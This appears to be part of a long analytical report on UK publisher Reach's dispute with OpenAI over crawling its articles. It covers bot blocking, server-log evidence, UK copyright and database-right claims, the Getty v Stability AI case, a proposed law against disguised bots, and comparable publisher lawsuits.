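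A paywall protects an article from crawlers only if the server withholds the text until the reader logs in. Some websites send the whole article and hide it in the browser, but a crawler can still read the hidden text. Reach's subscriptions wouldn't help much because they leave most articles free. When OpenAI launched GPTBot, it promised to exclude paywalled content, which would protect a premium investigation but not a free article like the pool story.

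Publishers can also charge bots for access through Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system or a similar service from TollBit. In autumn 2025 one publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that it sent training bots to TollBit and let search bots through free. An AI company that doesn't want to pay can go without the page or look for another copy, so the price a publisher can charge depends on how well it and its syndication customers block bots that don't pay.

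Blocking OpenAI could lose Reach some readers, because ChatGPT sends people to publishers' sites. Reach has already lost many visits from Google Discover, so it may be reluctant to turn any away. One publisher's search team told its colleagues "Please don't block these guys" after noticing more visits from AI products.

Letting crawlers in can be expensive too, because they add to server load and can reduce advertising revenue. Advertising companies check for visits by bots because advertisers don't want to pay to show them ads. Digiday reported that aggressive AI crawling was causing more of publishers' traffic to be flagged as invalid. Reach relies heavily on advertising exchanges, and if a big exchange blocks a site for this reason, the site can lose a double-digit percentage of the demand for its advertising space.

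### What Reach could prove

The easiest evidence for Reach to collect is in its server logs. For each request, a log typically records the time, the page, the name the program gave, and its IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection). Anyone can fake the name, so OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use. If an entry has the name GPTBot and an address on OpenAI's list, Reach has strong evidence that OpenAI requested the page.

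The logs may also show that OpenAI knew Reach didn't want its articles crawled. A crawler has to request robots.txt to read it, and OpenAI sometimes labels those requests so that website owners can spot them. If GPTBot fetched a robots.txt file that disallowed it and then copied the pool story, Reach could use the logs to show both steps.

But a log can't show what OpenAI did with the page afterwards. It also wouldn't record a copy that came from a customer's website, and a disguised scraper's visit would look like an ordinary reader's.

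To test whether OpenAI trained on its articles, Reach could turn off ChatGPT's web search, give it the opening of an old article and ask it to continue. If the model produced several paragraphs almost word for word, the article was almost certainly in its training data. If it didn't, that would prove little, because models can reproduce only a small part of what they were trained on.

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Reach would therefore have the best chance of finding memorised text from its most widely syndicated articles, but those are also the hardest to trace to a particular source. In future, Reach could give each customer a slightly different version of an article. If ChatGPT then repeated a phrase that appeared in only one version, Reach would know which customer's copy it came from.

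Citations are better evidence of grounding. Suppose ChatGPT tells a resident that the pool will close, links to the Manchester Evening News and includes a detail that no other outlet reported. If Reach's log also records a visit from ChatGPT-User a few seconds earlier, there is little doubt that ChatGPT used the article. If the link goes to a customer's website instead, Reach at least learns which copy ChatGPT used. However, chatbots sometimes cite the wrong page, and an answer without a link may still be based on Reach's reporting.

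Only a court could force OpenAI to open its records. In November 2025 an American court ordered it to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a letter quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users, whether or not the emails are relevant.

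OpenAI (2025) told the court two days later that it had already proposed a narrower search, partly by n-gram matching. In this method, a computer searches the conversations for any run of a set number of words, say eight, that also appears in a publisher's article. This works well for finding copied sentences, but it would miss most answers in which ChatGPT gave the news about the pool in different words. Those paraphrased answers may matter more to a publisher worried about losing readers.

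Conversations show what ChatGPT told people but not necessarily what OpenAI trained it on, so Reach would want the training data itself. Common Crawl's files record the web address of each page. If OpenAI kept similar records, they could show whether a story came from the Manchester Evening News or from one of Reach's customers. An English court might order OpenAI to disclose less than an American court would, because disclosure in England is generally narrower.

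### A law against disguised bots

British publishers want Parliament to make bots identify themselves. In June 2026 the Conservative MP Damian Hinds introduced a bill that would require operators of bots that systematically copy UK websites to declare their identity and purpose, according to InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*. The full title of UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) also mentions a register of operators. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, supports the bill.

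In PoliticsHome's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), Hinds argued that a website owner who knew who was behind a bot could block it, let it in or negotiate a price. Hinds and the News Media Association both say that 99% of bot traffic is either unwanted by website owners or impossible for them to verify. That figure, from the network company Fastly, is less alarming than it sounds because it covers every kind of bot, and a bot that can't be verified isn't necessarily harmful.

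Tobitt wrote that the bill was unlikely to become law without the government's support, but could influence other legislation. Its second reading, the first main debate, was due on 16 October, the same week Reach announced its Google deal.

The bill would probably help Reach more against scrapers that might supply OpenAI than against OpenAI itself, which already names its crawlers and states their purposes. But a company that disguises its bots to get round a block may not want to join a register, especially if it is based abroad. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons expected that finding the real operators and pursuing them across borders would remain complex and expensive.

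New York's legislature has passed a similar measure for news sites. It would let publishers request a subpoena to identify a bot's operator. In June, the law firm Clark Hill expected the governor to decide on it after the November election (*New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers*, 2026).

EFF, an American digital rights group, has asked the governor to veto it. EFF points out that journalists also use disguised crawlers. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers disguised as ordinary Firefox browsers to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own products in search results. If the crawlers had been identifiable, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them something different. EFF accepts that heavy crawling strains websites, but thinks identifying the operator won't fix that.

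An exemption for journalism and research would answer part of this objection, although somebody would have to decide who qualified. Publishers could still choose to block useful crawlers. In an article carried by Techdirt's *Scraping stories*, Tori Noble of EFF warned that websites that admitted only approved bots could shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay.

Some local news outlets already block archives. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes a petition from more than 200 journalists, one of whom covers part of New York State and relies on old articles from newspapers that have since closed. Reach plans to close three local websites. If a publisher blocks archives to keep AI companies out and later shuts down a website, its articles may become unavailable to anyone outside the company.

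## What could Reach claim against OpenAI, and what usually follows such a letter?

Reach could sue OpenAI for infringing its copyright or database right, or for breaking the terms of its websites. The claims in its letter are not public, so this section covers those open to any British publisher. Copyright is the obvious choice, but UK copyright law applies only to acts in the UK, and OpenAI probably trained its models elsewhere. Reach may have a better claim over ChatGPT answers that reproduce its articles for people in Britain. Similar disputes have led to a deal, a lawsuit or years without a visible result.

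### What the letter changes

OpenAI doesn't have to do anything about the letter, but English courts expect the two sides to write to each other before a claim starts. Under the general rules on pre-action conduct, the claimant summarises its case and says what it wants. The other side should reply within 14 days in a simple case, or up to three months in a very complex one, and both should consider settling. A judge can later make a party that ignored these steps pay more of the legal costs.

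Lawyers usually call the claimant's opening document a letter of claim. Almost 40 independent publishers of books and journals sent such letters to several AI developers in February 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). If Reach's letter sets out its case as fully as those letters did, Reach can sue once OpenAI has had time to reply. If it is only a short demand to stop scraping, Reach should send a fuller letter before suing.

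The letter also weakens a possible defence of implied permission, since OpenAI can hardly claim to have had Reach's permission after receiving it. In its American litigation with The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI argues that they gave implied permission for the copies its browsing tool made before they blocked it. PPC Land reported that OpenAI announced the ChatGPT-User crawler in March 2023 and explained how to refuse it, but the Times did not fully block it until April 2024. OpenAI could try the same argument on Reach, whose sites were still admitting AI crawlers in February 2024. But an unchanged robots.txt file is weak evidence of consent, and English courts are cautious about implying a licence.

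However, sending a letter doesn't pause the six-year limit Reach has for bringing a copyright or contract claim. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, so a claim over articles it copied in the UK to train that model had probably expired before October 2026, unless OpenAI deliberately concealed the copying. Each new copy starts a new six-year period, and companies that are negotiating can agree to pause the time limit.

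### Copying articles for training

To win a claim under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 that OpenAI copied the swimming pool story to train a model, Reach would have to prove that it owns the copyright and that OpenAI copied all or a substantial part of the story in the UK without permission. Ownership is easy to prove if a staff reporter wrote the story, because employers own what their journalists write for them. Freelance and news agency articles on the same website may belong to someone else.

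Storing the page electronically counts as copying, so Reach would not have to show that the finished model contains the story. But copyright protects only the reporter's wording, so anyone may report that the pool is closing.

The UK has no general fair use defence like the one OpenAI relies on in the United States. OpenAI would need one of the specific exceptions in the Act, and two come up most often in arguments about AI.

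Section 28A allows a temporary copy if it is transient or incidental, forms an essential part of a technological process and has no economic significance of its own. Its only purpose must also be to pass the work between other people over a network or to enable a lawful use. The Supreme Court accepted in 2013, and the EU's top court in 2014, that the exception covers the copies a web browser makes while someone reads a page.

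Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* called temporary copies made during training a legal grey area. OpenAI's case would be weak if it kept a dataset for months and used it for several models, but better if ChatGPT fetched the pool story for a single answer and then deleted it. Reach would reply that a copy used to answer a customer's question has obvious economic significance.

Section 29A lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, known as text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, so it would struggle to rely on this exception. It could not easily use copies made by a university or charity either, because a copy made under section 29A infringes copyright if someone uses it for another purpose or passes it on without the owner's permission.

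On training, then, OpenAI has no strong exception in UK law. Its best answer is that the copying took place somewhere else.

### The problem of place

If OpenAI copied the pool story onto servers in Texas and trained a model there, Reach has a copyright claim under American law, not British law, even though the reporter, the newspaper and most of its readers are in Manchester.

Getty Images, the picture agency, ran into this problem in the leading British case. It accused Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, of scraping millions of Getty's photographs for training without permission or payment. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) describes Getty's original claim as "broad and ambitious", but little of it survived the trial.

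Getty dropped its training claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. It also dropped its claim over the images Stable Diffusion produced. Hogan Lovells explained that Getty's database right claim depended on those two, so it ended when Getty dropped them.

In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a ruling of 16 December on what should happen next in the case, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. She had the order record that Getty had given them up, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. No British court has therefore ruled on whether training on copyright material without permission is lawful.

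The High Court issued the main judgment, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, on 4 November 2025. The remaining copyright question concerned secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing goods that someone else may have made. For example, a company commits it by importing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Parliament wrote these rules with goods like pirated books in mind.

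According to Slaughter and May, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, and that people imported it whenever they downloaded it in the UK. Getty did not claim that the model contained copies of its photographs. The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, like software, but held that a model that does not store or reproduce the photographs is not an infringing copy of them. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks.

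She allowed Getty to appeal because the point was new and important, and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. The case had reached the Court of Appeal by early November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). No decision appears to be public yet.

Slaughter and May also reported that Getty has permission to appeal. A win for Getty could make an AI company liable in the UK for a model it trained abroad. Reach would still have difficulty using that against ChatGPT, because people in Britain send questions to OpenAI's servers and do not download the model, so OpenAI could say that it imports nothing. Reach would have a stronger claim over the models that OpenAI lets people download, or if OpenAI keeps copies of its main models on British servers. In either case, Reach would have to prove that OpenAI had reason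 to know of the infringement, and the letter would help it do so.

Popple and Acton (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out that the appeal will not settle whether Stable Diffusion stores its training images. The answer could be different for a language model that can reproduce an article. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the court treated as copying. English courts do not have to follow that ruling, but Reach could cite it to distinguish ChatGPT from Stable Diffusion.

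Reach could instead sue in the United States, where much of the training probably took place, but it would then face the fair use defence. It would also be in a weaker position than The New York Times on damages. American law sets a minimum of $750 in damages for each infringed work, but generally only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement. A local British newspaper is unlikely to have registered its routine stories.

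### Answers that reproduce an article

The location of OpenAI's servers is less of an obstacle when ChatGPT shows a Reach article to someone in Manchester, because Reach could argue that OpenAI is communicating the work to the public in the UK. Reach would have to show that the answer contained a substantial part of the article. Whether a part is substantial depends on its quality as well as its length, and English courts have followed a European ruling that 11 words can be enough if they express the author's own creativity.

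Long word-for-word copying seems to be rare. According to OpenAI's filing in the Times case, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances, or about one in 830,000. PPC Land reported that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. The publishers also tried to extract their articles with more than 250 million prompts. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

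Judging by these numbers, Reach might find few examples, and a court would award little for a handful of them. The numbers would not be a defence in England, though, where a single substantial copy can infringe. OpenAI could also rely on exceptions for quotation and for reporting current events, if it used no more than was fair and credited the source. One quoted sentence with a link to the Manchester Evening News might qualify, but half the article probably would not.

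More often, ChatGPT tells the resident in its own words that the pool is closing. Reach still loses the visit, but it has no copyright in the fact.

Reach could instead complain about the copy OpenAI made to write the answer, but here too the evidence could work against it. In the Times case, OpenAI said its browsing tool sends a query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, receives links and short extracts, and then decides whether to open any pages. It said more than 96% of the copies the publishers attributed to the tool involved only Bing's extracts. If the same is true of Reach, most of the alleged copies would be a few lines that Microsoft's crawler collected, and Reach presumably wants Microsoft to keep listing its pages.

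In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. Their ruling will bind courts in Ireland, where Reach also publishes, but not those in England.

### Database right

A separate right protects databases that took a substantial investment to build, even if their individual entries aren't protected by copyright. It lasts 15 years. Reach would have to show that OpenAI extracted or reused a substantial part of such a database, for instance the archive of the Manchester Evening News.

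The investment must have gone into obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Money spent on creating them does not count, under a 2004 European case about horse racing fixtures. OpenAI could therefore argue that Reach spends its money on writing articles and that the archive is a by-product. Reach would answer that a reporter at a council meeting is collecting facts, and that it also pays to organise and maintain the archive. Reach's argument is reasonable, but it might not succeed.

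Database right suits a claim about grounding in one respect: repeatedly and systematically taking small parts of a database can add up to taking a substantial part. Reach would therefore not have to prove that OpenAI copied the archive all at once. If ChatGPT opened a few Reach pages every minute for a year, Reach could count them together. But it would again have to connect the extraction or reuse to the UK, which is easier if the answers go to British users.

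### Website terms and the £500 article

A contract claim would avoid most of these problems. If OpenAI agreed to Reach's website terms and then broke them, Reach would not need to prove that its articles were original or that OpenAI copied a substantial part of them, and the location of the servers would matter much less.

Some smaller publishers are trying to build a system on this idea. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 UK websites had added "search-only contracts" to their terms. The Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, wrote the contract and lets any website use it for free. The contract forbids AI companies to copy and reuse articles without permission and sets a price for doing so, typically £500 per article.

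The publisher first questions a chatbot to show that it has used an article. It then sends the AI company an invoice. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher starts a claim online, which costs about £50. A county court decides the claim, usually without lawyers. If the publisher wins but still isn't paid, it can send bailiffs to the company's British offices.

Chris Dicker, whose company runs Trusted Reviews, told Ponsford that AI companies "agree to the terms the moment they access our site". This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a contract needs acceptance and a crawler can't read terms and decide whether to accept them. English law does allow people to make contracts through machines, as drivers do when they enter an automatic car park, provided they can see the terms before they are committed. By analogy, OpenAI might be bound if it sent its crawler to a site knowing what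 the terms were. A link at the bottom of a web page is poor evidence that it knew. The contract's designers suggest putting a link in robots.txt, which is better evidence because crawlers request that file.

A cease-and-desist letter could be even better evidence if Reach enclosed its terms, because OpenAI could no longer say that nobody there had seen them. OpenAI could still say that it had rejected the terms, and Reach would have to persuade a court that continuing to crawl amounted to acceptance.

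The £500 price could also be challenged. English courts won't enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. The Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge in 2015, so a charge meant to deter is not automatically a penalty. But the roughly 200,000 daily scrapes of Trusted Reviews continued after the site added the terms. If each one took a different article, the bill would be £100m a day, which no court is likely to award. The publisher's lawyers might instead defend £500 as a standard licence fee, but they would then want evidence that somebody had paid it.

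The small claims track is generally limited to £10,000, which would cover 20 articles at this price. A win there would not bind other courts. The publisher would also have to sue the right OpenAI company, which may not be the one with an office in London. Two trade bodies, the Association of Online Publishers and the Professional Publishers Association, support the scheme, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Ponsford did not name Reach among the publishers using it.

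For a company of Reach's size, the contract may be more useful as a supporting argument than as a source of £500 payments. It would probably work less well in the United States, where federal copyright law can override claims under state law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a New York judge rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on that ground. The judge also found that Ziff Davis had not shown that its instructions to bots were a technical barrier that OpenAI had illegally bypassed.

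### UK government policy

Parliament could settle many of these questions. On the main one, the government previously favoured allowing AI companies to mine copyright works for commercial purposes unless the owner opted out. It abandoned that proposal in a March 2026 report, saying that it "no longer has a preferred option", as Lewis Silkin noted. It does not appear to have chosen another since.

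The existing law therefore remains in place, including the rule that the data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. That law is better for Reach than the opt-out plan, which might have let OpenAI use any article that Reach had failed to reserve, but it doesn't help with training done abroad.

Publishers are now pressing for a narrower measure. In October, senior figures at eight national newspapers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill that would make bots identify themselves. The editors of two Reach titles, the Express and the Daily Record, were among those who signed (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). Even if the bill became law, a court would still have to decide whether the copying was lawful.

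### Four disputes and where they stand

| Dispute | How it began | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mumsnet and OpenAI | Licensing talks failed, and Mumsnet announced legal action in July 2024 | No public outcome |
| The New York Times and Perplexity | The Times sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2024 | The Times sued in December 2025; the case was still open in June 2026 |
| Folha and OpenAI | Folha sued in August 2025 | They settled with a commercial agreement by June 2026 |
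| The New York Times and OpenAI | Talks failed, and the Times sued in December 2023 | The judge had yet to rule on fair use in early November 2026 |

Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, is the closest legal parallel to Reach. It accused OpenAI of scraping more than six billion words and demanded that the company delete them. TechRadar's *Mumsnet is launching a legal complaint against OpenAI for scraping its content* reports that the complaint alleged infringement of copyright and database right, as well as breach of the site's terms of use, and that it was the first such action against OpenAI in the UK. Mumsnet acted after licensing negotiations failed, according to Hersey (2024) in *OpenAI faces legal action by UK parenting platform Mumsnet over copyright*.

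More than two years later, there is no public sign that Mumsnet's dispute with OpenAI has ended in a judgment, a settlement or a withdrawal. In June 2026, Press Gazette still described Mumsnet as suing OpenAI. It is unclear from the early reports whether Mumsnet had filed a claim in court or only threatened one. Reach's dispute could easily remain unresolved for as long, since British publishers face a difficult argument about where any copying took place and OpenAI has little reason to hurry.

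The New York Times was more direct with Perplexity, the AI search company. It sent a cease-and-desist letter, which EMARKETER covered in *NYT sends Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, pushing back on data scraping*, and sued a little over a year later. On the same timetable, Reach would sue OpenAI around the end of 2027, so silence from both companies in the first few months would not mean much.

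Folha's settlement with OpenAI shows that the company will sometimes pay a newspaper that has sued it, but Reach has only sent a letter. Tobitt's report doesn't give the amount, so Folha may have won a good fee or accepted a modest one to end an expensive case.

The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI has become the main American test case. It now includes four other groups of plaintiffs, who together say OpenAI used 10.8 million works. On 4 September, both sides asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide central questions without a trial.

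OpenAI relies on two 2025 rulings from California, which found that Anthropic and Meta made fair use of books in training their models. The Times says those cases are different because the book authors had not shown that the models' output competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The US government has sided with OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the court has also dismissed several of the publishers' claims, most recently in August.

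A victory for OpenAI on training might not extend to grounding. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked in October to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers training the models behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI on grounding or output. They are waiting for the judge to rule on their request for sanctions against the company, a request ABC News reported in July in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Any trial would take place in 2027 at the earliest.

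### Deal, lawsuit or stalemate?

Suing in England would be a poor investment for Reach unless it had good evidence of copying in the UK. Getty had to pay about 70% of Stability AI's legal costs, with £4.4m due as a first instalment, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI and Copyright* (2026). Getty also had to pay its own lawyers. The Court of Appeal could change the costs order, but £4.4m is almost a third of the yearly shortfall in Reach's digital revenue.

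The likely award is too small to make up for that risk. English courts usually set copyright damages at roughly what a reasonable licence would have cost, although they can award more for flagrant infringement. Reach could therefore spend several million pounds to win little more than the $1m to $5m a year that OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers in 2024. A court order to stop using Reach's articles could be worth more, especially if OpenAI could not easily remove them from its systems.

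The Times could win much more. It lists about six million articles, and if the court counted all of them separately, the American minimum damages of $750 each would come to about $4.5bn. OpenAI has a strong reason to fight or settle a claim of that size. Reach can't threaten a comparable claim in an English court.

Reach may do best to keep its dispute open while spending little on it and letting the Times pay for the test case. If the Times wins, OpenAI will have to worry about claims from every other publisher whose articles it copied in the United States, including Reach, and should be more willing to buy a licence. If OpenAI wins, Reach's American claim over training will lose most of its value, and its British claim will be no stronger than before. Waiting is risky, though, because copyright claims in the United States have a time limit of only three years.

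Reach could still get a deal without suing. OpenAI signed with the Guardian and the Financial Times, neither of which had sued it. The letter might persuade OpenAI to talk, particularly if Reach has server logs that show OpenAI's crawlers ignoring robots.txt. It might also annoy OpenAI, which no longer seems eager to sign news publishers. We can't tell from the four disputes which effect is more common.

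These four disputes are also a poor basis for estimating Reach's chance of being paid. One has ended in a deal, two are in court and one seems to have stalled. Two of the four involve The New York Times, which is far richer than Reach and can sue at home under American law. Three are unfinished, and any of those could still end in a settlement. All four are also famous, which makes them unusual. If OpenAI quietly paid a publisher after receiving a letter, or ignored the letter until the publisher gave up, the public would probably never have heard about it.
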